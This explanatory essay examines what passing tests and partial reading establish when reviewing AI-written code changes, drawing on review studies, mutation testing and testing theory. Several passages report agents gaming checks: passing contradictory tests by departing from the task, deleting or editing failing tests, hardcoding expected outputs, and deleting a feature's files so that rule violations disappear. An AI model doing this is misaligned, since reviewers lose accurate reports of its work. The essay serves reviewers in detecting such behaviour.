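# What tests and spot-checks guarantee when reviewing AI-written code changes

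## How AI-written changes are reviewed, and what a guarantee means

In code review, people examine a proposed change to a program before it is merged. A change, which most programmers know as a pull request, is a set of edits to one or more files, shown line by line against the old version, with a description of their purpose. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process: an author submits the change, one or more reviewers read the edited lines and comment on them, the author revises, and the reviewers accept or reject the result. If they accept it, someone merges the edits into the shared program. Teams use review to catch defects, but also to spread knowledge of the code among themselves.

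Many changes now come from coding agents, AI systems that take a task, look through a program's files, edit them and open the pull request. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 such changes, made by five agents on the code-hosting site GitHub up to August 1, 2025. In one example, GitHub's own agent, Copilot, received a written request, made the edits and wrote a detailed description. A human reviewer then commented, and Copilot responded with another edit and a reply.

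Reviewers often accept an agent's change once its tests pass and a few parts of it look right, without knowing how the rest of the program works. From the outside, this looks like ordinary review. What the reviewers can justifiably believe about the change depends on exactly what they checked, so the terms need careful definitions.

### A change that adds refunds

Suppose a company runs a payment service that charges customers' cards and keeps a ledger of who paid what. The company asks an AI agent to add refunds, and the agent returns a change that edits 40 functions (named pieces of code that each do one job, such as charging a card). All 300 tests pass. The reviewer reads 8 of the 40 functions, finds nothing wrong in them, and has to decide whether to approve the change. This example is invented, but overly large changes are common. Of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues'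 question about them, 47% said they encounter changes that are too large at least half the time.

One line of the change might be `ledger.append(payment_id, -amount)`, which records money going out.

A behavioural test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. For example, `assert refund(payment=100, amount=30).remaining == 70` tries a single refund of 30 on a payment of 100 and passes if 70 remains. The test doesn't check how the code arrived at 70.

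The oracle is whatever decides that 70 is the right answer, which here is just the number after the `==`. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines it narrowly, as what determines whether a given test should pass or fail on a given version of the program, so it doesn't require a complete account of the system. The same paper notes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. If the card company kept a fee of 2 on the original payment, one engineer might expect 70 to remain and another 68. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses the title's phrase for the general difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect, and notes that without an automatic oracle a person has to judge.

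It also matters where the 70 came from. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, sorts oracles into seven kinds by the source of their authority. The number might come from a written requirement, a person's judgement, an earlier version of the program, or a second program that does the same job. Some oracles need no specific number, only a general expectation such as "the program should not crash". The number may also have been copied from the present code's output, in which case it records what the code does, whether or not that is correct. Or a language model may have supplied it from its own sense of what refunds should do, without writing that down where a reader could inspect it. Either of these last two can happen when one agent writes both the code and the tests.

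A specification is a statement of what the program must do. For refunds, one part of it is `sum(refunds(p)) <= p.amount` for every payment `p`, which means the company never refunds more than it received on that payment. Very often nobody has written this down, and people realize they all assumed it only when the program violates it.

A local invariant is a property that should always hold at one place in the code and that a reader can check by reading that place. If `refund` begins with `if amount <= 0: raise ValueError`, a reader can tell from the function alone that the lines after the check only handle a positive amount. The rule about the total is not a local invariant, because the total depends on every function that can create a refund and on what happens when two of them run at the same time.

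In a spot-check, the reviewer checks local invariants at some places in a change but not others. For example, the reviewer might confirm that `refund` begins with `if amount <= 0: raise ValueError` but never open `retry_refund`.

### Programming as theory building

The reviewer in this story may lack global understanding, which means knowing how the parts of a system work together and why, well enough to predict what a change does elsewhere. Examining single functions, however many, does not provide it. In the classic account, *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up as they work, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory can do a thing and can also explain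 it, justify it and answer questions about it.

Naur named three abilities that come with having the theory of a program. The first is to explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, such as which event at the bank a ledger entry in the payment service stands for. The second is to explain why each part is the way it is, such as why the code only adds ledger entries and never edits old ones. The third is to respond well to a request for something new by seeing what it resembles in the existing program. A programmer with the theory of the payment service would notice that a refund is a lot like a chargeback (a payment that the customer's bank reverses), and would look at how the program handles chargebacks before writing anything.

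His main case concerns a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the full annotated text, extensive written discussion of the design, and group A's personal advice. It sent its designs for the extensions to group A for review. In several major cases, the designs made no use of facilities that were already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Instead, group B had proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A spotted this instantly and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible but no longer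 effective.

Group A was in effect reviewing code with global understanding, which group B had not gained from reading the documents carefully. Naur does not report that group B's designs would have computed anything wrongly, so tests might not have exposed their flaws. He wrote that a programmer can usually make a given modification in many ways that are all correct in their outward behaviour, though some are "wholly inconsistent" with the theory of the program. An agent could build refunds beside the chargeback code, repeating half of it, and pass all 300 tests. A year later, somebody might correct a rule in one copy without knowing that the other needs the same correction.

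How far to follow Naur is another matter. His evidence is experience, his own and that of people he knew, and some of his conclusions are very strong: he held that nobody can re-establish the theory of a program from its documentation alone. One can doubt that and still accept the modest point that reading some of the text, even attentively, leaves a person short of knowing the program. (Naur also thought that only human beings could hold such a theory. Whether a coding agent can is a separate question from whether the person who approves its change does.)

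A developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described an AI-written change that fixed its intended problem but damaged the way users normally view their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. In the survey, 24% of developers said that, at least half the time, the author of a change could not explain or justify it. This is close to Naur's test for whether a programmer lacks the theory of a program.

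### Who reviews agent-written changes

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes from the AIDev collection, all from fairly popular GitHub projects, and found no trace of review on 61% of them. Among the reviewed changes, 59% had comments from AI agents only, 10% from people only, and 31% from both. A person visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of all the changes.

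Duma and colleagues treated every change without comments as unreviewed, but a maintainer can read every line and approve the change without writing anything. Such silent approvals do not seem to account for many of the changes without comments. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) covers the same 33,596 changes, counts formal reviews as well as comments, and finds that 39.7% drew one or the other from an account other than the author's. That leaves about the same share with no recorded review as Duma and colleagues found. Neither count can detect reading that left no record.

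Within the repositories (projects' stores of code) that also had human-written changes in the sample, agent-written changes got a review slightly more often than human-written ones, 71% against 65%, and a person took part in about 30% of either kind. So the 61% probably has more to do with which projects the agents were working in than with people being more lenient towards agents' work. On agent-written changes, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting failure, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. The remaining comments don't all show that someone examined the code either, because Duma and colleagues count remarks as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

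These changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, and review habits have changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed a sample of public projects until February 2026. Among merged changes, the share of agent-written ones with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to roughly 12%, close to the 14% for human-written ones.

That is a large improvement, but the human was often the developer who had set the agent to work. Averaged over projects and over the whole period, that developer was the only person to look at 40% of the agent-written changes. For human-written changes, the author was the only person in the discussion 21.5% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the developer counts as a separate reviewer if the agent is the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent is a tool. What the developer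 knows about the code matters more here than which label applies. Someone who typed "add refunds" and skimmed the result lacks an author's knowledge of the code and has little of a reviewer's.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that, in projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. They suggest that projects decide what to review by how risky it seems. That is a reasonable way to prioritize, but later reviewers will rely on those tests.

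People inside companies report more reading than this. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) covers a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev, sponsored by CodeRabbit, a vendor of AI code review. In the survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, while 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail. 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote.

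Reviewers' standards are, if anything, stricter for AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. For an AI-written change, 55% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence to approve it, against 28.5% for a human-written one, and fewer were satisfied with test coverage (how much of the code the tests run). Reviewers don't always have time to meet these standards. Of the developers who responded to Newman and colleagues, 35% said that at least half the time they review less thoroughly than they want to. People also disagree about whether anyone has to read every line. On this evidence, the reviewer who read 8 of the 40 functions is not unusually careless.

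### Three meanings of "guarantee"

Suppose this reviewer approves the refund change and tells a manager that the tests and the reading guarantee it. The manager could interpret that in three different ways.

One kind of guarantee is logical, meaning that no error of a given kind is possible. Some logical guarantees take little effort to get. If the programmers wrote the service in Rust and declared the refund as `amount: u64`, a type that holds only whole numbers from zero upwards, then no refund can have a negative amount, no matter which part of the program requests it. This assumes that the compiler works properly. The guarantee also rules out only negative amounts, so the type would still allow a refund of 500 on a payment of 100. A logical guarantee holds only if its assumptions do and covers only what it states, and people tend to forget the second limit.

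The manager might instead hear a statistical claim, such as that fewer than one refund in a thousand comes out wrong, with a stated level of confidence. This allows for errors but limits how common they are. It requires different assumptions, namely that someone drew the test cases at random from the kinds of refund customers will actually request, and that a trustworthy oracle judged each result. Three hundred tests that an agent wrote to cover the situations it thought of are not a random sample, so they can't support this claim even if they all pass.

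The third meaning is empirical and refers to the share of errors that the check has caught before. People measure this by applying the check to changes with known or deliberately planted errors and counting how many it catches. Researchers' detection rates for human and AI reviewers are of this kind. These rates apply to the refund change only to the extent that its errors, if it has any, resemble the ones counted. Nobody can confirm that resemblance beforehand without already knowing the errors, so it remains a judgement, which is more reliable when the earlier changes came from similar agents working on similar programs.

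All three are reasonable things to want, and a reviewer can do good work with any of them. Confusion starts when people take evidence for one as evidence for another, which happens most easily with tests. "All 300 pass" sounds like logical proof, and it is very nearly conclusive evidence that the program gave the expected results on those 300 inputs. Any belief about the next refund, which no test tried, needs further evidence. Even the 300 passes are only as reliable as the expected results that a person or an agent wrote into the tests.

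## Judging the tests before relying on them

The 300 passing tests in the refund example support the change only if wrong code would have made some of them fail. A reviewer can verify this before counting the passes as evidence, and can also find out whether the tests check what the company asked for, who wrote them, and whether the code's author could see them. None of this requires reading the 32 functions that the reviewer skipped.

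### Do the tests check what was asked?

Some of the best evidence on this comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing AI models. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. A model writes code for a feature from a description, and the benchmark then tests both the new feature and what already worked. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

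*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark it had encouraged others to adopt. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then reviewed those tasks by running each project's tests, reading its code and investigating why models had failed. After several repeats, a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 tasks broken, or 27% of the benchmark. In a second review of the same 286 tasks, five experienced software engineers looked at each task and formed their own view before using the AI analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter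 hadn't flagged.

The audit found four main kinds of fault, which are easy to imagine in the refund change:

- Overly strict tests insist on details that nobody asked for, such as the exact wording of an error message.
- An underspecified request leaves out something that the tests require. The tests might expect an email to the customer when the request never mentioned one.
- Low-coverage tests check only part of the request. They might try full refunds when the company also asked for partial ones.
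- A misleading request points towards the wrong behaviour, for example by saying that the company returns the card fee when the tests expect it to keep the fee.

Overly strict tests mostly waste time by rejecting good code, while low-coverage tests let bad code through. The engineers' review and the agent review differed most on low coverage. The engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. A reviewer who asks an AI agent whether the tests are adequate may therefore not learn about some of the gaps in coverage.

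A single test can be too strict and too weak at once. Take this one:

`assert refund(payment=100, amount=150).error == "Refund exceeds balance"`

The refund test rejects a correct program whose message reads "Amount too large", but accepts a faulty one that checks each refund against the original payment without counting earlier refunds. With that program, a customer who paid 100 could get 60 back twice. More tests would catch the faulty program, but added tests can only reject more programs, so somebody has to loosen the existing test to accept the correct one.

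Tests often end up like this because someone wrote them alongside one particular piece of code, so they follow its details closely and try only the inputs its author had in mind. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the weakness from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The password has to be text, so the correct fix converts it with `str()`. The project's test tried only the password `'secret'`, which is already text, so 25 AI-written fixes without the conversion passed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark that the Django task comes from, gives an example of the strictness. A model may reorganise code sensibly and still fail because it renamed a function that the tests call.

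Careful vetting doesn't entirely prevent this. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers screened the tasks, three to each task, and Epoch AI still estimated that 5–10% had errors. Yu and colleagues later strengthened the tests for half of its 500 tasks.

These tests came from ordinary projects, where they were usually used to check only the code submitted with them. When a reviewer uses a project's existing tests to check an agent's code, the task is harder because the tests weren't written for that code, much as in a benchmark. As a precaution, the reviewer can go through the request one requirement at a time and look for a test that would fail if the code didn't implement that requirement. For the rule that refunds never add up to more than the payment, such a test must make at least two refunds on the same payment. If none of the 300 tests does this, passing them is no evidence that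 the code follows the rule.

### Would the tests fail if the code were wrong?

Teams often answer this with line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run at least once during the tests. It's cheap to measure, and a low figure is informative, since a test can't detect an error in code that it never runs. A high figure is much less informative. Suppose one of the 40 functions decides whether a refund is allowed:

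```
def can_refund(amount, remaining):
    return amount <= remaining
```

and the agent supplied two tests for it:

```
assert can_refund(30, 100) == True
assert can_refund(150, 100) == False
```

Line coverage is 100%, because any call runs the function's only line. The comparison also comes out both true and false, which is the idea behind branch coverage, a stricter measure that requires each decision to go both ways. But coverage depends only on what ran. It would still be 100% if somebody removed `assert`, `== True` and `== False`, leaving two bare calls that check nothing.

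Mutation testing gets closer to the question. A tool makes a small edit to the code, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, and runs the tests on the edited copy, which testers call a mutant. If a test fails, it has killed the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has survived. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, leaving aside mutants that behave exactly like the original, which no test could kill. Four mutants of `can_refund` give these results:

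| Code | `can_refund(30, 100)` | `can_refund(150, 100)` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `amount <= remaining` (original) | True | False | Both tests pass |
| `amount >= remaining` | False | True | Killed |
| `True` | True | True | Killed |
| `False` | False | False | Killed |
| `amount < remaining` | True | False | Survives |

The mutation score is three out of four, or 75%. The surviving mutant rejects full refunds, which are probably the most common kind, and neither test checks one. Adding `assert can_refund(100, 100) == True` kills the mutant. A survivor like this is often more useful to a reviewer than the score because it identifies a specific missing test.

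Real errors are not usually one wrong character, but in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward gave two reasons why catching mutants is still evidence that tests can catch real errors. One is the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that programmers write nearly correct programs, so a faulty program differs from a correct one by small mistakes. The other is the coupling effect, which *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes as a coupling between simple and complex faults, so that tests that detect the simple ones will probably detect the complex ones too.

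For human programmers, the coupling effect is better supported than the competent programmer hypothesis. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) notes that several rigorous studies agree that the coupling effect exists, but that evidence on the hypothesis is inconclusive, with one study finding mutants similar to real bugs and another finding significant differences. The coupling effect does have exceptions. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) uses an earlier classification of 357 real faults in Java programs. Of these, 262 were coupled to mutants, meaning that a test that detected all the relevant mutants also detected the fault. Another 32 needed stronger or new kinds of edit, and 63, or 18%, were not coupled to mutants at all. This might happen with refunds. If `remaining` leaves out a refund that the bank is still processing,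 `can_refund` gives the wrong answer even though its own line is correct, and tests that kill every mutant of that line can miss the error.

These findings may not hold for AI-written code. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, conclude that mutants do not couple with the faults of language models. They collected 6,066 faulty programs that five models had written for short Python tasks. For each program, they assembled sets of AI-written tests that matched the mutation score of the whole pool of tests. A set triggered the fault if at least one of its tests made the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. On average, this happened in only 32% of cases. Sets chosen for line or branch coverage did about as well, at 33% and 39%.

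The conclusion goes further than this evidence. Hamidi and colleagues kept only hard faults, those that fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered, and then took the hardest one for each task and model. Choosing faults this way partly guarantees a low rate, and there were no human faults chosen the same way for comparison. Most of the models' faults were easy to detect, and the researchers had set aside 59% of the faulty programs they first collected because ordinary testing would reveal them. The experiment therefore leaves open whether AI mistakes are less coupled to mutants than human ones, but it does establish that tests can score well on mutation or coverage and still miss most of the hard errors.

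A set of tests with higher coverage or a higher mutation score does not reliably catch more bugs. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write about 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods (functions), each with a known bug and a known fix. When the models saw the fixed code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage or mutation scores also caught more of the real bugs, with a correlation of about 0.86 for each score. The relation was weak among sets of tests from the same model. When the models saw the buggy code, coverage was a poor guide to bug detection even across models. The number of tests was also a poor guide.

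These figures are least informative in the situation reviewers usually face, where they have one agent's tests for code that may be wrong. A report of "300 tests with 98% coverage" should not reassure anyone much. Individual surviving mutants are still worth examining, as are mutants that more closely resemble real mistakes. Yu and colleagues used a language model to write plausible but wrong versions of a correct fix, found the ones that passed the existing tests, and added tests to reject them. They also had the model write correct alternatives, and loosened any test that rejected one. This method addresses both tests that are too weak and tests that are too strict, but it depends on deciding which versions are wrong, which they left to a majority vote of three models.

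### Who wrote the tests?

Mutation testing can also miss a mistake shared by the code and its tests, which matters a great deal when one agent writes both. Suppose the agent mistakenly wrote `amount < remaining` instead of `amount <= remaining`, then tested it with `assert can_refund(100, 100) == False`. The test passes. If a mutation tool then replaces `<` with `<=`, the program becomes correct but the test fails, so the tool counts the mutant as killed and the mutation score goes up.

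Zhao and colleagues describe a real bug in a Java method that was supposed to compare two pieces of text by their contents. The method returned false whenever the program stored them in different forms. A model that saw the fixed code wrote a test that expected `"abc"` to equal `"abc"` in another form. When the same model got the same instructions with the buggy code, it wrote a test that expected them to differ.

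Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this matters. They had five models test their own faulty programs in two ways. In one, the model wrote the tests in the same conversation where it had written the code, as a coding agent normally would. In the other, it wrote them in a new conversation and saw only the task description. The tests from the shared conversation caught about 14% of the faults, and those from the description alone caught 25%. Both kinds ran between 95% and 99% of the lines, so a reviewer couldn't have told them apart by coverage. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close the gap. When a model could see the code, also giving it the task description helped by only about two percentage points, so it seems to have relied mainly on the code.

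The tests miss faults mostly because their expected results are wrong. Hamidi and colleagues' test sets triggered roughly a third of the hard faults, but a test failed because of the fault in only 1–2% of cases. In the rest, the expected results either matched the faulty behaviour or were wrong in some other way. When the researchers hid the code and had the models write new expected results from the task description, detection rose by about seven percentage points on average in the sets chosen for mutation score, but didn't change in the sets chosen for coverage. This difference is strange, because new expected results should have the same effect however the tests were chosen, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

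An agent's statement that it wrote and ran tests is also weak evidence because those tests may check very little. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined the test files that agents created while working on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For all five models with enough files to study, the files had more lines that printed a value for the agent to read than lines that checked one. On the tasks it solved, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 such prints and 5 checks. Printing values can help an agent understand a program, but a test file that only prints values will pass unless the program crashes.

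Chen and colleagues also tried to change the models' test-writing habits, telling two models to write new test files and two others not to. The number of solved tasks changed by between 0 and 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant. The models date from late 2025. "Solved" here means passing the benchmark's own tests, so the study could have missed small effects on correctness. Still, a test file that an agent wrote while working is only a weak reason to trust its code.

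*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) finds that Claude's tests are no weaker than human-written ones. This is compatible with the other results. A test that checks for exactly what the code does now will catch later changes that break it, which is a large part of what tests are for. But it can't reveal that the current behaviour is wrong, which is what the reviewer of a new change needs to know.

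Getting the tests from someone else would help, but how much depends on whether the two authors make different mistakes. If each author independently errs on one refund request in a thousand, both will be wrong on only one in a million.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that multiple programs failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

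People can make the same mistakes without talking to each other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 1% of refund requests are tricky, and each author gets a tricky one wrong 10% of the time and gets the rest right. Each author is then wrong on one request in a thousand. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one request in a million. Here the chance is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times higher. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the 1986 result to shared readings of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and overlapping patterns of reasoning.

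Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, using the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a screening of 200 cases. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometry mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' agents and in all three languages.

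Ron and colleagues still reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs by combining the programs in threes and taking a majority vote. Much of that drop came from outvoting one program with 10,469 failures. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

A test author is in much the same position as one of these programmers. If the refund request doesn't specify what happens to the card fee, a second model or a colleague may well make the same assumption as the agent. Someone who writes the expected results from the request, without looking at the code, avoids copying the agent's mistakes. But where the request is unclear, somebody still has to ask the people who made it what they meant.

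### Could the author see the tests?

A coding agent typically runs the project's tests, reads the failures and edits the code until everything passes. This is usually sensible, and human programmers do it too, but it makes passing tests weaker evidence that the code is correct, because the agent edited the code to pass them. In an extreme case, the code contains something like `if amount == 30: remaining = 70`, which passes a test for a refund of 30 but doesn't handle any other amount.

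*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how readily models do such things. Its tests contradict the written task, so a model can pass them only by departing from the task. Some models did this often, but much less often when the researchers hid the tests. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) cites this benchmark and another as evidence that agents have deleted or edited failing tests, or written the expected outputs directly into the code.

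The usual protection is a held-out test, one that whoever wrote the change could not see. If code passes the visible tests but fails held-out tests of the same requirements, it may fit the visible examples too closely, or the held-out tests may be more thorough. About a fifth of the fixes that had passed the benchmark's original tests failed when Yu and colleagues added more. Because the benchmark hides its grading tests from agents, those failures reflect weak tests more than agents that had studied them. Even a few held-out tests are useful to a reviewer if they check the same requirements as the visible tests with different inputs.

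Agents can also satisfy a check in ways that its author never considered. In November 2026, Wynter reported an experiment with 25 small changes to open-source projects. Each change added a feature and broke at least one rule, such as a ban on printing to the console from certain parts of the code. Three Claude models, each working as an agent, had five runs per change to review it against the project's conventions and fix any problems. Quite often they removed the problem by removing the feature, mostly by deleting or emptying a file that the change had added. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, did so in 13 of 125 runs, the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 in 31, and the largest, Fable 5.1, in 44.

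A reviewer who checked only whether the violation was gone would have counted these deletions as successes. By that measure Fable fixed 80% of the changes, but it kept the feature in only 45%. The deletions literally satisfy the instruction, since deleting a file also removes any violations in it. The agents could not compile code or run tests in this experiment, so an ordinary test of each feature might have stopped some of the deletions.

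Wynter then gave the agents findings from a commercial checker that knew the projects' rules and also reported deleted files. Removals fell to 7, 2 and 0 runs. They rose again to 19, 29 and 17 when the report of deleted files was switched off, so pointing out rule violations alone was not enough to protect the features. Wynter's company sells the checker, which is a reason for caution about how well it performed overall. This is less of a concern for the counts of deletions by agents working alone, because a separate scoring program produced them, although the same team wrote that program.

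The agents also got around the improved check. In some Python projects, they kept the file but deleted only the code that broke the rule, which was the behaviour the change was meant to add. Another problem was that an agent sometimes fixed only what the checker reported. One change broke four calls to a function, and the checker reported one of them. Haiku fixed only that call in four of its five runs, whereas without the checker it fixed all four calls every time.

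A reviewer can look for most of this directly. The line-by-line comparison of old and new code shows deleted files, removed checks and edited tests, and searching the program for numbers used in the tests may turn up expected outputs written into it. If a project rule had forbidden negative ledger entries, the refund agent could have complied by deleting the line `ledger.append(payment_id, -amount)`. The rule check would pass and customers would still get their money back, but the ledger would not record the refunds. A test that makes a refund and then checks for it in the ledger would fail.

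## Working out what a passing test run shows

Suppose the reviewer has found that the 300 refund tests expect the right results and that plausible wrong versions of the code fail at least one of them. The agent's change passes all 300. The reviewer still has to work out what this implies about the refunds that no test covers.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the best-known answer in 1972, when he wrote that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". A failed test proves that a program is wrong somewhere, but a passed test proves only that it is right on that input. Zhu, Hall and May's 1997 survey of testing research, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, explains that Dijkstra was arguing against relying on tests at all.

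The newsletter article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that Dijkstra knew there were exceptions. If a function has a limited number of possible inputs, someone can test them all. For whole-dollar amounts up to 1,000, `can_refund` has about a million possible inputs, which a computer can test in seconds. The `refund` function is harder to test exhaustively because its result also depends on the payment's history and on what the rest of the service is doing at the time.

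### When a pass would prove the program correct

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked what a set of tests would need for a pass to prove that the program has no errors. They studied test criteria, which are rules for what counts as enough testing, such as "run every line at least once". Many different sets of tests can satisfy the same criterion. They defined two properties that a criterion might have:

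- A criterion is reliable if all the sets of tests that satisfy it agree. If the program passes one of them, it passes every other.
- A criterion is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one set of tests that satisfies the criterion can reveal it.

Their theorem is that if a criterion is both reliable and valid, any program that passes one set of tests satisfying the criterion is correct. Suppose the program passed that set but contained an error. Because the criterion is valid, the program would fail some other set that satisfies it. But because the criterion is reliable, a program that passes one such set must pass them all. This is a contradiction, so the program has no error.

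The version of `can_refund` that wrongly refuses full refunds, `amount < remaining`, shows that a test criterion can have one of these properties without the other. If 100 remains on the payment, the criterion "test one amount below 100 and one above" is reliable, because every such pair passes, but it isn't valid, because no such pair reveals the error. "Test any two amounts" is valid, because some pairs include 100, but it isn't reliable, because most pairs don't. "Test 100 and one other amount" has both properties for this function, but a tester would need to suspect an error at exactly 100 to know to use it.

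Zhu and colleagues cite a 1980 objection by Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand that every criterion is either reliable or valid for any given program, so having only one of the properties doesn't show that a criterion is useful. For example, if every set of tests that satisfies a criterion passes, the sets all agree, which makes the criterion reliable even if it is useless.

The criteria that teams commonly use do not have both properties. Morell and Hamlet (1981), in *Error Propagation and Elimination in Computer Programs*, give a tiny example, a function that should return the larger of two numbers:

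```
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    else:
        return -a
```

The tests `larger(1, -1) == 1` and `larger(-1, 1) == 1` both pass. Together they run every line, branch and path in the function, but `larger(2, 5)` still returns -2 instead of 5.

*Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* (Howden, 1976) proves that no mechanical procedure finds, for every program, a set of tests without this weakness. Howden calls a set of tests reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect, which differs from Goodenough and Gerhart's use of the word. A small reliable set does exist for each program. If the program is wrong, one input on which it fails is enough, and if it is right, any set will do.

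Morell and Hamlet trace results of this kind to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops running. Suppose a procedure could produce a finite reliable set of tests for any program. For any program M, we can write a checker that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. The checker satisfies the specification "always output 0" only if M never stops. Running the checker's finite set of tests would therefore show whether M ever stops, for any M, which contradicts Turing's proof.

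Testing can still prove a program correct if the program is of a restricted kind. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that a finite set of tests is enough if the program and the correct program both belong to a known, finite set of candidates. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates, or about 20 for a million candidates. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* restricts the problem to programs whose control structure has a fixed number of states, as when a refund goes from requested to approved to paid. But passing tests can't show that a program is of the restricted kind, so someone has to know that beforehand.

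### How many failures could 300 passes hide?

Without such knowledge, the reviewer can still put a limit on how often the program fails, provided that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose a fraction p of real refund requests would go wrong. A request drawn at random succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n requests drawn independently all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

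(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 tests, p is 0.0099, or just under 1%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n. If the company handles 10,000 refunds a day, 300 passes are compatible with up to about 100 failures a day.

| Random tests, all passed | 95% upper limit on failure rate | Failures at 10,000 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Up to 100 a day |
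| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 1 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | Up to 1 every 100 days |

The program may be much better than the limit, or even perfect. But a program that got 10 refunds a day wrong would still pass all 300 tests about three times out of four.

The formula assumes that the tests were drawn independently and in the proportions of real use, but ordinary tests meet neither condition. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) distinguishes testing to find failures from testing to gain confidence. Someone looking for failures should try strange inputs, such as a refund of zero or a refund on a payment from ten years ago. These inputs are useful because they are unusual, but that also makes them a poor sample of normal use. The true failure rate may be far below 1% if the 300 tests concentrate on difficult requests,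 or far above it if they concentrate on easy ones.

Tests also tend to resemble one another. Suppose the agent wrote 20 distinct tests and made 15 versions of each by changing the amount. If the versions in each group always pass or fail together, the reviewer has 20 pieces of evidence instead of 300. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1% to about 14%, or 1,400 failures a day.

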